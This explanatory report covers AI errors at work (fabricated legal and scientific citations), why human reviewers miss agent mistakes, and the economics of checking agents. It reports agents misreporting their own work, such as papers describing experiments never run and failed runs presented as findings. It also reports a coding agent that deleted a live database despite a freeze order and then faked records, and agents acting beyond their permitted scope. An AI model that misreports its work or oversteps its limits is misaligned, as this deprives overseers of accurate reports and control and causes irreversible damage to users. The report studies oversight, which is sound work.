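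The best-known early example is from 2023, when two lawyers in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. After the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers supplied supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had defended the false cases instead of correcting them.

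Judges can make the same mistake. In Mississippi, a federal judge's order contained a non-existent appeal decision, invented legislative text and statements from fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool, and the court said the draft should never have entered the record. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an appeals court took the judge off the case in October 2026. Such an error is potentially more harmful than a lawyer's, because people must obey an order until another court overturns it.

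Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database mostly covers cases in which a court found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that a lawyer quietly corrected before the judge ruled. It also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. The problem would be rare if the 2,334 cases came from a million such filings, but serious if they came from 20,000. Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered.

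Comparisons between countries are unreliable too. Vaquill AI (2026) reports that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed as of 12 October were American, but American court records are also unusually easy to search. Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) classed 64% of his 100 British entries as involving people without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers, but he warns that this doesn't show which group makes more errors. Some of his entries are only suspected uses of AI.

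The number of cases Charlotin recorded fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. The latest figures will probably rise, because he seems to be still adding older cases. The database grew by about 150 cases between mid-October and late November, more than the total dated to the fourth quarter so far. But the fall began too early in the year for late additions to explain all of it. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. Lawyers may also have become more careful after seeing colleagues fined.

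### Fewer invented sources, other mistakes

Other evidence also suggests that newer models invent fewer sources. Researchers repeated published tests of 50 weaknesses on 20 language models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models almost never cited academic works that don't exist, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*.

False references in published science have nevertheless increased. Topaz and his colleagues found suspicious references in about one in 1,600 papers from 2023 and one in 435 from early 2026. In medical and life sciences papers, the rate rose roughly tenfold over a similar period, to one in 277, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*. False references can increase even while models improve, because papers take months to appear, many people use older or cheaper models, and far more people now write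 with AI. An organisation can reduce the risk by using a current model, but it has little control over which models its suppliers and freelancers use.

The errors that stronger models still make may be harder to find. Artificial Analysis tested models on long office projects with thousands of source files. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that a person could find only by combining several sources, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on just 3% of the tasks.

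An agent can also misreport its own work. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems each and had them write up the results. Inc. Russia reports that about 114 of the 135 papers failed checks of scientific integrity, mostly because they described work that the agent hadn't done. Some gave figures that contradicted the agent's logs. Checking for invented references wouldn't reveal this, because the false claims are about what the agent did.

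GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed, but its lead is doubtful because it was also the judge, and models tend to favour their own writing. The count of 114 is approximate, because human scientists agreed with Astra's quality judgements in only about two-thirds of cases.

### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, tested whether models could do its staff's jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. People graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, where 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

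In the first round, in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the kind of error that can account for the missing 35%. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, and an editor who read only the resulting article could have found this quite interesting.

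In November Epoch tested six newer models, and none met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model be the only editor of its own drafts.

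The result partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had already removed one, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that work. Two Claude models also reached the level of a contractor, though not an employee, at analysing a data centre. The test covers one small organisation with demanding standards, and a draft that scores 82% can still save an employee time. But the result suggests that Epoch would be unwise to publish such a draft without review.

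### Faster writing and "workslop"

In the best-known experiment on writing with AI, published in *Science* in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short tasks such as press releases and reports, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time. Evaluators who didn't know who had used it rated their work 18% higher, and weaker writers improved most.

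Models have improved a lot since then, so the gains could now be larger. But the tasks were short and required little specialist knowledge, and the writers didn't have to find sources that a reader could check. The results therefore apply better to a press release than to a report like Deloitte's. In April, Fortune (2026) reported less encouraging preliminary findings from MIT. Across a range of workplace tasks, AI mostly met minimum standards and still needed a person's help to produce good work.

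A writer who sends a colleague unchecked AI text saves time, but the colleague then has to spend time dealing with it. In September 2025 researchers at BetterUp Labs and Stanford University's Social Media Lab called such text "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. BetterUp sells coaching to companies, including advice on working with AI. The researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time American employees, and 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month. These employees estimated that each instance took them nearly two hours to deal with. The researchers put the cost at $186 a month per affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

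These figures are weak evidence of the total cost. The employees estimated from memory and often had to guess whether a colleague had used AI. People also sent each other empty reports before language models existed. The $9 million also leaves out the time that senders saved. If an employee saves three hours by having an agent write a market summary, and five colleagues each spend 40 minutes working out what it means, the company loses 20 minutes. With only two recipients, it would gain an hour and 40 minutes, if the summary was correct.

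## Why people assigned to review agents miss errors

Companies that worry about an agent's mistakes usually ask someone to review its work. In recent experiments, reviewers missed roughly half of the mistakes, often while confident that they had checked properly. Psychologists understand many of the reasons, because people supervised machines long before AI agents existed.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with automated factories and aircraft. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. But the operators no longer get the practice they need to take over, and they have to stay alert while almost nothing happens, which people can't do for long. As the automation improves, operators become less prepared for its rare failures.

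In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together the experiments that followed. They distinguished complacency, which means monitoring a system too little, from automation bias, which leads people to overlook problems the system hasn't flagged and to act on its advice when it is wrong. Complacency appeared mainly when other work competed for people's attention. They found both in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice didn't cure complacency and that training and instructions didn't prevent automation bias. Telling a refund clerk to "check carefully" is therefore unlikely to change much.

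### Following the recommendation

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct an AI system that favours one race. Its 528 online participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable. Participants first chose without help, then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased (at rates based on tests of real models) or completely one-sided. The results for well-paid jobs were as follows.

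| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Complete bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Complete bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the AI's bias almost exactly when it was moderate and resisted it only slightly when it was complete. Previous hiring experience made no measurable difference. But they had to choose three of four equally good people, so the AI's advice was a reasonable way to break a tie. Even a diligent reviewer who sees one shortlist at a time could miss a moderate bias, because finding it requires comparing many shortlists. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025)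 cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review, but that review is evidently a weak safeguard against this kind of error.

Professional recruiters were more willing to disagree with the AI, though this didn't always help. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to judge 44 job applications each for the applicants' mathematical ability, which an international skills test had already measured. He randomly assigned the recruiters either no AI or one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Recruiters with the 85% AI followed it 74% of the time and spent about 19 seconds on each application, while those with the 75% AI followed it 53% of the time and spent about 30 seconds.

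This experiment is only weak evidence that better AI makes reviewers perform worse, though people often cite it as proof. Recruiters were right about 72% of the time without AI, 74% with the better AI and 75% with the weaker one. The last two figures are too close to distinguish (p = 0.52). Recruiters did better with the weaker AI only on a second measure, which also took their confidence into account, and that difference was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06). The instructions also praised the better AI more warmly, and Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, suspects that this wording may explain some of the difference. The experiment found a much clearer effect on time.

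Collins also points out that the AI with 85% accuracy would have done about ten percentage points better without the recruiters. On Dell'Acqua's figures, for every 100 applications, the recruiters corrected roughly eight of the AI's 15 mistakes but overruled it about 18 times when it was right. This is a rough estimate, but it shows that reviewers can both miss errors and introduce new ones. An employer who counts only the errors that reviewers catch will think the reviewers are helping.

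The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they viewed AI more favourably. An approval screen that requires one click to approve but a completed form to reject is therefore poorly designed.

Automation bias may be weaker in real jobs than in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while the other four all tested experts on their normal work. But experts can also be misled. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from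 an AI. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong.

### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for particular objects, much as airport staff search luggage. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

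Improving an agent can make its reviewer less useful. Suppose a shop's agent gets 100 of 1,000 refunds wrong and the reviewer misses 15 of them. The shop then buys a better agent that gets only ten wrong, and the reviewer misses three. Customers are much better off, but the reviewer now catches seven errors instead of 85 in the same number of hours. At some point the shop would gain more by giving that person other work.

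*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of supervision with a coding agent. The 36 participants all knew at least basic Python, and each completed six programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a mistake that made the automatic checks fail in another two, and contained a silent error that passed the checks in the remaining two. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent errors, even though the researchers had warned them that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

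A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. When a silent error came straight after a failed check, participants caught 12 of 24. When they had completed one correct task in between, they caught one of 11. This fits what one person told the researchers in an earlier interview: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." However, the figure of one in 11 comes from only six people, and some errors were much harder to find than others, so the real difference may be smaller.

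The interviewees said they checked important work more carefully and let trivial work through, which is a sensible use of limited time. But a run of good results is weak evidence that the agent will handle an unfamiliar kind of case correctly, such as the first return of a sale item after a month of full-price returns.

### Starting from the agent's answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Unlike automation bias, it doesn't require trust in the machine. If the agent proposes a $40 refund under clause 6 of the returns policy, even a sceptical reviewer may read clause 6, see that it fits and approve the refund without reading clause 7, which excludes sale items. Someone who started with only the customer's message would have to look for the right clause and might read both.

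In the hiring experiment, some participants told Wilson and colleagues that the AI's recommendations hadn't been important to their decisions. Yet these participants' choices shifted by 49% on average when the recommendations completely contradicted racial stereotypes, and by 4% when the recommendations matched them. The researchers treat this part of their analysis as exploratory, but it suggests that reviewers can't reliably tell how much an AI has influenced them.

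Agents also supply much of the evidence that reviewers use to judge them. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. In another study, experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests, and that an agent would follow its plan. The 45 citations in KPMG's withdrawn report may well have reassured readers who didn't open them.

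In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who caught the error spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. The successful reviewers were probably using that time to read the code and think about the requirements. A manager who measures reviewers by clicks or cases per hour could easily reward those who miss errors.

### Too many requests for approval

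Approval fatigue means paying less attention to each request because there are so many. It probably explains why many users turn approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of these. In 80 of the 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically, which some users had chosen to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it can allow any code in the file to run. The reports cover only problems, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

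A high approval rate is also a poor measure of satisfaction. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A company that widens its agent's permissions because staff have approved 99% of its requests may be relying on approvals that staff gave without thinking.

Reducing the number of approval prompts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to allow each action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action,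 such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group let through 60% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 40% in the group that decided on every action. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

Participants had mostly chosen "ask", which postponed the decision. They then approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Eighteen requests are hardly enough to tire anyone, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Some participants may have liked what the agent proposed. An employee spending the company's money has less excuse for approving an extra purchase because it looks useful.

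### What employees say about their own checking

The University of Melbourne and KPMG, which sells advice on AI, ran the largest survey on this subject. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The survey report, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), states that 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of AI.

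The 66% includes 24% who said they did this "rarely". The other 42% did it at least sometimes, which is a better figure for habitual carelessness. Most of these employees were using general-purpose chatbots, so the survey doesn't show how often people check agents that act on their own. Relying on unevaluated output can be reasonable, for instance when an employee asks for ten possible names for a meeting room.

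Self-reports can reveal checks that people knowingly skip, but not checks they wrongly believe they have done. The participants who confidently missed silent errors would probably not have described themselves as careless. The survey's researchers also note that some employees may have hidden bad habits, even though the survey was anonymous. Both problems suggest that the true figures are higher than those reported. Self-reports are still somewhat informative. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants who caught one silent error and missed the other generally said they had been more thorough on the one they caught. But participants who rated their thoroughness highly overall hadn't necessarily checked more than those who gave low ratings.

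Employees with AI training were more likely than those without it to say they regularly evaluated AI output critically (53% compared with 40%), but also more likely to report using AI carelessly or inappropriately (63% compared with 46%). The difference in careless or inappropriate use remained after the researchers allowed for how often people used AI. Perhaps trained employees know better how to check and also feel entitled to decide when they don't need to. We can't tell from the survey what the training itself changed, because employees who already liked AI may have been more likely to take the training.

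### Does using agents make people worse at overseeing them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand a task to an agent get less practice at it, and so become less able to judge whether the agent did it well. New employees may never acquire the skill. A bookkeeper who has only ever approved an agent's entries may not notice when it files stock as an office expense.

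Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' reactions. If tired reviewers approve whatever has a confident summary, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries over work that is easy to check. This is a plausible prediction about how developers might use approvals, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened.

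There is good evidence that reviewers need skill in the underlying task. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An employer choosing someone to review an agent's accounting work should therefore put accounting knowledge ahead of experience with agents.

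It is less certain whether using AI erodes that skill. The most worrying evidence comes from a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). In procedures without AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one such growth fell from 28% before its introduction to 22% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes could explain part of the fall. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, about half of employees said they at least sometimes relied on AI to do a task instead of learning how to do it. This could keep them from developing skills, but it doesn't measure lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't show that people become worse at finding errors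 in work such as invoices.

Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent approve more automatically than beginners but also interrupt more often, which is some evidence that using agents doesn't quickly destroy people's ability to supervise them. But people can interrupt because the agent is visibly stuck, and silent errors give them no such prompt. Those who use the agent for hundreds of sessions may also have been better programmers to begin with. The finding that agent experience neither helped nor harmed error detection is also evidence against a rapid loss of this ability, but 36 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and an experiment lasting a few hours can't measure a loss that takes years.

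People can adapt to working with agents when they find out what they missed, although Mitchell and colleagues reject the idea that they will simply adapt as they did to search engines. They point out, correctly, that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants saw how their solutions had done after their first three tasks. They fixed 28% of the silent errors before this feedback and 51% afterwards, though practice with the software may explain some of the improvement. Someone who approves refunds may never learn which approvals were wrong, and could repeat the same oversight for years.

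Findings from programming apply only partly to office work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on human oversight consists largely of artificial checking tasks and theoretical arguments, with little observation of people at work. Programmers can test an agent's code by running it, and they usually have to work with the code afterwards. Few office reviewers can run a similar test, and an employee with a queue of 500 invoices gains little from finding an error and may fall behind by looking for one. These differences probably make office reviewers worse at catching errors. But comparing one refund with one order is much simpler than understanding a page of unfamiliar code, so a clerk with enough time could do better than the programmers did.

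### Changes to the reviewer's task

The best-tested change is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer, so that it can't anchor their judgement. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs made participants less likely to follow wrong suggestions than simply showing the suggestion with an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chooses its approval screen based on staff preference may choose one that works poorly.

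Deciding before seeing the AI's answer makes reviewers more independent, though not necessarily more accurate. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who became less likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters using the AI that was 85% accurate already overruled it too often, so more independence could have made their results worse. The method is most promising where the reviewer has information that the agent lacks, such as something a supplier said by phone.

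The radiologists took no longer when they had to decide first, presumably because they examined each image anyway. Office reviewers who currently glance at a summary would need much more time. Suppose approving a refund takes 20 seconds and working out the correct amount takes a minute. Reviewing 1,000 refunds a day would then take nearly 17 hours instead of under six. A shop could reasonably have reviewers decide first only on large or unusual refunds, and accept that it will miss some errors in small ones.

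Careful checking takes time. Participants in the programming experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a silent error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The extra five minutes included time spent fixing the error as well as finding it.

Short training against bias is easier to provide, but the evidence that it works is weaker. In the hiring experiment, some participants took a five-minute test of their unconscious associations before they chose candidates. According to the university's summary, this reduced bias by 13%. In the study, however, that figure describes a trend, and no direct comparison between groups was statistically significant.

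Employers can also test reviewers by planting known errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into luggage scans. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this. If a shop adds ten false refund requests to a day's 1,000, the reviewer has only 1% more to read. A reviewer who normally catches 90% of errors has about a 1% chance of catching six or fewer of the ten, so a result that bad would be a strong reason to investigate. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors more common, and they provide the feedback that ordinary approvals lack. The shop has to make sure its software can't pay the false requests, and it has to vary them, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests while still missing real errors.

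Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotating people between tasks, regular work without AI and an end to productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. They suggest tracking whether reviewers take less time or disagree less often as the day goes on, but acknowledge that managers could misuse these records to judge employees' performance. Most of these ideas come from research on older kinds of automation and are still largely untested with people who supervise business agents.

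Collins would remove people from simple prediction tasks in which they make the AI's results worse. That is sensible if an employer has measured the agent's accuracy with and without the reviewer, and if the remaining errors are tolerable. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had little information beyond the application form. A clerk who can open the warehouse record and see that 20 kettles never arrived is much better placed to improve on the agent's answer, if the job allows time to check.

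## Why organisations rely on agents they have not verified

Many organisations use AI agents that their managers say they don't trust. Some of this apparent contradiction comes from the wording of survey questions about trust, and some from a sensible effort to save money, because checking every result can cost more than the errors would. But organisations also skip checks that would save more than they cost, often because nobody has the job of counting errors.

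### Deployed but not trusted

The best-known figure on trust in agents is 6%, the share of respondents to Harvard Business Review Analytic Services' *From the Edge to the Core* who said their organisation fully trusted agents to handle core processes from end to end. The July 2025 survey covered 603 Harvard Business Review readers, all of whom helped make technology decisions at organisations that had at least considered using agents. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software, sponsored it. In a foreword, Workato's chief information officer uses the 6% to argue that companies need the kind of software Workato sells.

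Respondents had to choose one description of how far their organisation trusted agents. The 6% chose a very demanding one, whose examples were the whole of procurement, from finding a supplier to paying it, and the whole of an employee's time at a company. Another 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, 39% trusted them with supervised work or complex work outside the core, and 8% didn't trust them with business operations at all. In total, 88% trusted agents with at least some work. A shop in the 43% could, without contradiction, let an agent answer questions about opening hours but not choose suppliers. Only 9% had fully deployed agents.

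In a later survey, Forrester Consulting questioned 409 senior IT decision-makers for Boomi (2026), a company that sells software for connecting business systems. Of these, 86% said their organisation had moved beyond the pilot stage, but only 34% trusted the actions their agents were taking. Boomi's *The $2 Million Mistake* (2026) divides the 86% into 58% that were still moving from pilot to production and 28% that were fully in production. The study's title describes the respondents as leaders at organisations "scaling agentic pilots to production", so the 86% isn't an estimate for businesses in general.

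Boomi's question was about what the respondents' own agents did, whereas the Harvard question was about handing over entire processes, so the rise from 6% to 34% isn't evidence that trust grew in a year. But at least 52% of Boomi's respondents (86% minus 34%) worked at organisations that had gone beyond pilots and didn't say they trusted the results, though some of them may have trusted their agents moderately. FutureCIO's *Study finds 86% of enterprises have deployed AI agents* (2026) reports "high confidence" among 55% of the best-prepared quarter of organisations and 22% of the least prepared, which suggests that the 34% includes only the most confident answers.

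Even so, relying on an agent without trusting it can be reasonable if its mistakes cost less than checking would.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth its cost when

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the agent's result is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error in time, L is the loss if nobody does, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose, for illustration, that a shop's agent gets 1% of cases wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, and each review costs $2. Reviewing an $80 refund saves 0.01 × 0.8 × $80 = $0.64 on average, so the shop loses an average of $1.36 per review. Reviewing a $5,000 payment saves $40 on average for the same $2. Below the break-even point of $250, the shop would be better off accepting the errors.

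Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, derive a more general version of this rule for insurers, in which a company should intervene exactly when the expected reduction in loss at least equals the extra cost of intervening. They use it to argue against fixed lists of dangerous tools, since the same database change can be harmless in a test system and very expensive in a live one. In their scoring method, whether an action could be undone mattered most, partly because their formula multiplies every other factor by irreversibility. The result still fits the rule. If a reviewer sees a refund only after the customer has the money, and the shop can recover half of such payments, the review saves half as much as it would have before payment.

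The assumption that reviewers catch 80% of errors is generous. Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed about 40% of silent errors, and if reviewers catch 40%, the break-even point doubles to $500. The formula also leaves out the harm reviewers do when they overrule correct work, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters often did.

### The case for light checking

For a lot of office work, checking every result is a waste of money. Few shops have a second employee review every $80 refund. If employees get 3% of refunds wrong, then by the figures above a review saves an average of $1.92, slightly less than it costs. The shop has even less reason to review each refund if an agent gets only 1% wrong.

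Reviewers' time is also limited. A shop that spends $2,000 on reviewing 1,000 small refunds saves $640, while the same reviewers could have saved $40,000 by checking 1,000 payments of $5,000. Having reviewers check everything probably makes them worse at catching errors in both, since people miss more errors when errors are rare.

Amplitude, a software company in the Harvard survey report, started its IT agent on seven simple, low-impact tasks, such as adding new users to online teams. If the agent adds the wrong person to a team, someone can usually remove them in a minute. Having an engineer approve each addition would achieve little and would make new employees wait for access.

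Organisations can also be too cautious. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance against such errors, but the worry seems real. The delay did no good if the agents were handling low-stakes, reversible tasks better than staff did.

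Some evidence suggests that serious trouble is uncommon. In a survey of about 500 organisations, McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) found that roughly 8% reported AI-related incidents, about the same share as a year earlier. This is only partly reassuring, because an organisation that doesn't look for errors will have few to report. The case for light checking depends on the stakes being low, mistakes being reversible and the agent making fewer of them than employees do. A manager can usually judge the first two from the task, but comparing the agent with employees requires data on both.

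### Where the rule fails

To apply the rule, a company needs to know how often the agent is wrong, which it can learn only by checking. For an $80 refund, a $2 review saves more than it costs when the error rate is above about 3%. If a shop assumes a rate of 1% but the true rate is 5%, it skips reviews that would save an average of $3.20 each. It could estimate the rate by reviewing 300 random refunds for $600. The reviewer would probably find two or three mistakes if the rate were 1%, and about twelve if it were 5%. Those 300 reviews are worth doing even if each one costs more than it saves, because the shop can use the results to decide whether to review the next 10,000 refunds, as long as the supplier doesn't change the model.

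L also depends on whose losses the company counts. If an agent wrongly refuses an $80 refund, the shop keeps $80 that it owes the customer. Unless the customer complains or leaves, L is negative for the shop, and a check that corrects the mistake only costs it money. An employer sees almost no loss when its agent rejects a good applicant. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call it "privately rational" to deploy unverified agents when the company gets the gains and other people bear much of the risk. Their theoretical model describes this incentive well but doesn't measure how often this happens. Courts can make the company bear the loss, as a tribunal did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, but only if the customer notices the error and pursues it.

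The calculation also treats every case separately, which is misleading if one fault can affect many cases. Suppose a shop makes 300 refunds of $80 a day. Each month there is a 2% chance that a model update makes 30% of them wrong until somebody notices, and those errors would cost about $7,200 a day. Ten random reviews a day cost $20 and have a 94% chance of finding at least one error on the first bad day. They cost $600 a month and save about $4,000 a month on average, mostly by ending a rare failure 29 days early. Yet if the shop considered each review separately at its usual error rate of 1%, it would conclude that no review was worth the $2 it cost.

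Finally, most of the expected loss can come from events that a company has never seen. If one action in 20,000 causes $1 million of damage, the expected loss is $50 per action. A reviewer who catches 80% of these events saves $40 per action, as much as with the $5,000 payments. But a trial of 1,000 actions has a 95% chance of containing no such event, and the company would probably conclude that the agent was safe. Trout and colleagues cite a coding agent from Replit that deleted a live database after its user told it to freeze all changes, and then faked about 4,000 records. Average losses from that agent's earlier, uneventful sessions would have been a poor guide to the damage.

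### Savings appear before errors

These are errors of calculation, and a careful company could correct them. But several features of organisations discourage anyone from trying.

A company sees the savings from an agent within weeks. Amplitude's head of IT says the seven simple tasks accounted for 40% of support tickets, so the agent "freed up 40% of my team's capacity". That figure is probably too high, because simple tickets take less time than difficult ones. He doesn't say how many tickets the agent got wrong. If the agent gave someone access to the wrong files, the company might not find out until an audit or a leak, long after it had assigned the engineers to other work.

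The same survey report suggests that organisations credit agents with gains early. Only a small minority of organisations had finished deploying agents, but among the 358 respondents whose organisations were using or piloting them and had seen benefits, 40% reported better productivity or efficiency and 33% reported lower costs. A pilot's results don't include errors that surface later, such as the kettles misfiled in January. Even so, in a survey for Asana, which sells software for managing work, 79% of organisations expected to build up "AI debt", meaning the growing costs of unreliable systems, poor data and weak oversight.

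### Counting volume instead of errors

Asana's survey of 2,025 workers also found that 18% of organisations measure the errors their agents make, according to Startups Magazine's *UK companies lack accountability on AI errors*. Yet 63% of the workers thought accuracy should be the most important measure. The other 82% of organisations don't know how often their agents make errors, so they can't tell whether light checking suits them.

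Companies measure the benefits of AI far more often. In the separate survey behind Asana's *State of AI at Work 2025* (2025), 85% of organisations that had redesigned their work around AI measured the return on their AI spending, as did 51% of the rest. If a company calculates that return from cases closed and hours saved, a wrong refund raises it as much as a correct one.

The 18% is approximate. An ordinary employee may not know that another department audits the agent. HR Dive also gives somewhat different results for other questions in Asana's survey, so the figure may cover only the British respondents, who made up about half the sample. Still, 15 of the 20 professional agent-building teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no formal benchmark.

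### Easy pilots and other people's assurances

Companies often choose the easiest work for a pilot. Kim Huffman, chief information officer of the software company Workiva, advises starting with processes that are already automated and have clean data. This is good advice for a first project, but it makes the pilot a poor guide to how the agent will perform on harder work. Suppose an agent gets 0.5% of simple requests wrong and 5% of complicated ones. A pilot with only simple requests will have an error rate of 0.5%. If the company then gives the agent an equal number of each, the rate will rise to 2.75%, more than five times as high.

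Permissions may also outlast the pilot that justified them. Compare the Cloud's *Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Are Scoped Correctly. Two-Thirds Haven't Actually Checked* reports a survey in which 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. Only 34% evaluated an agent's permissions when it tried to act, while most relied on periodic reviews or on permissions set once at the start. Nearly a third of pilots had been paused or abandoned, and many of these still had working access to company systems. The article does not name the survey's sponsor or give the number of respondents, so these figures deserve little weight, but the problem is familiar from employees who change jobs and keep their old passwords.

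A buyer that can't test an agent itself may accept the seller's figures or pay another firm to assess it. By some estimates, more than 500 firms in Britain offer assurance services for AI. Trout and colleagues warn that the national accreditation body has certified few, if any, of these firms, and that their quality probably varies widely. They also point out that an assessor stands to lose little money by approving a bad system. A buyer can reduce the risk of relying on a poor assessment by asking what the assessor tested and whose cases it used, because an agent that passed a test on another shop's returns policy may still misread the buyer's own.

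Even people paid to assess risk may take too much on trust. Trout and colleagues point out that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risks adequately, but only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature" and the underwriters' clients aren't the businesses Deloitte questioned.

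### Competitors and missing owners

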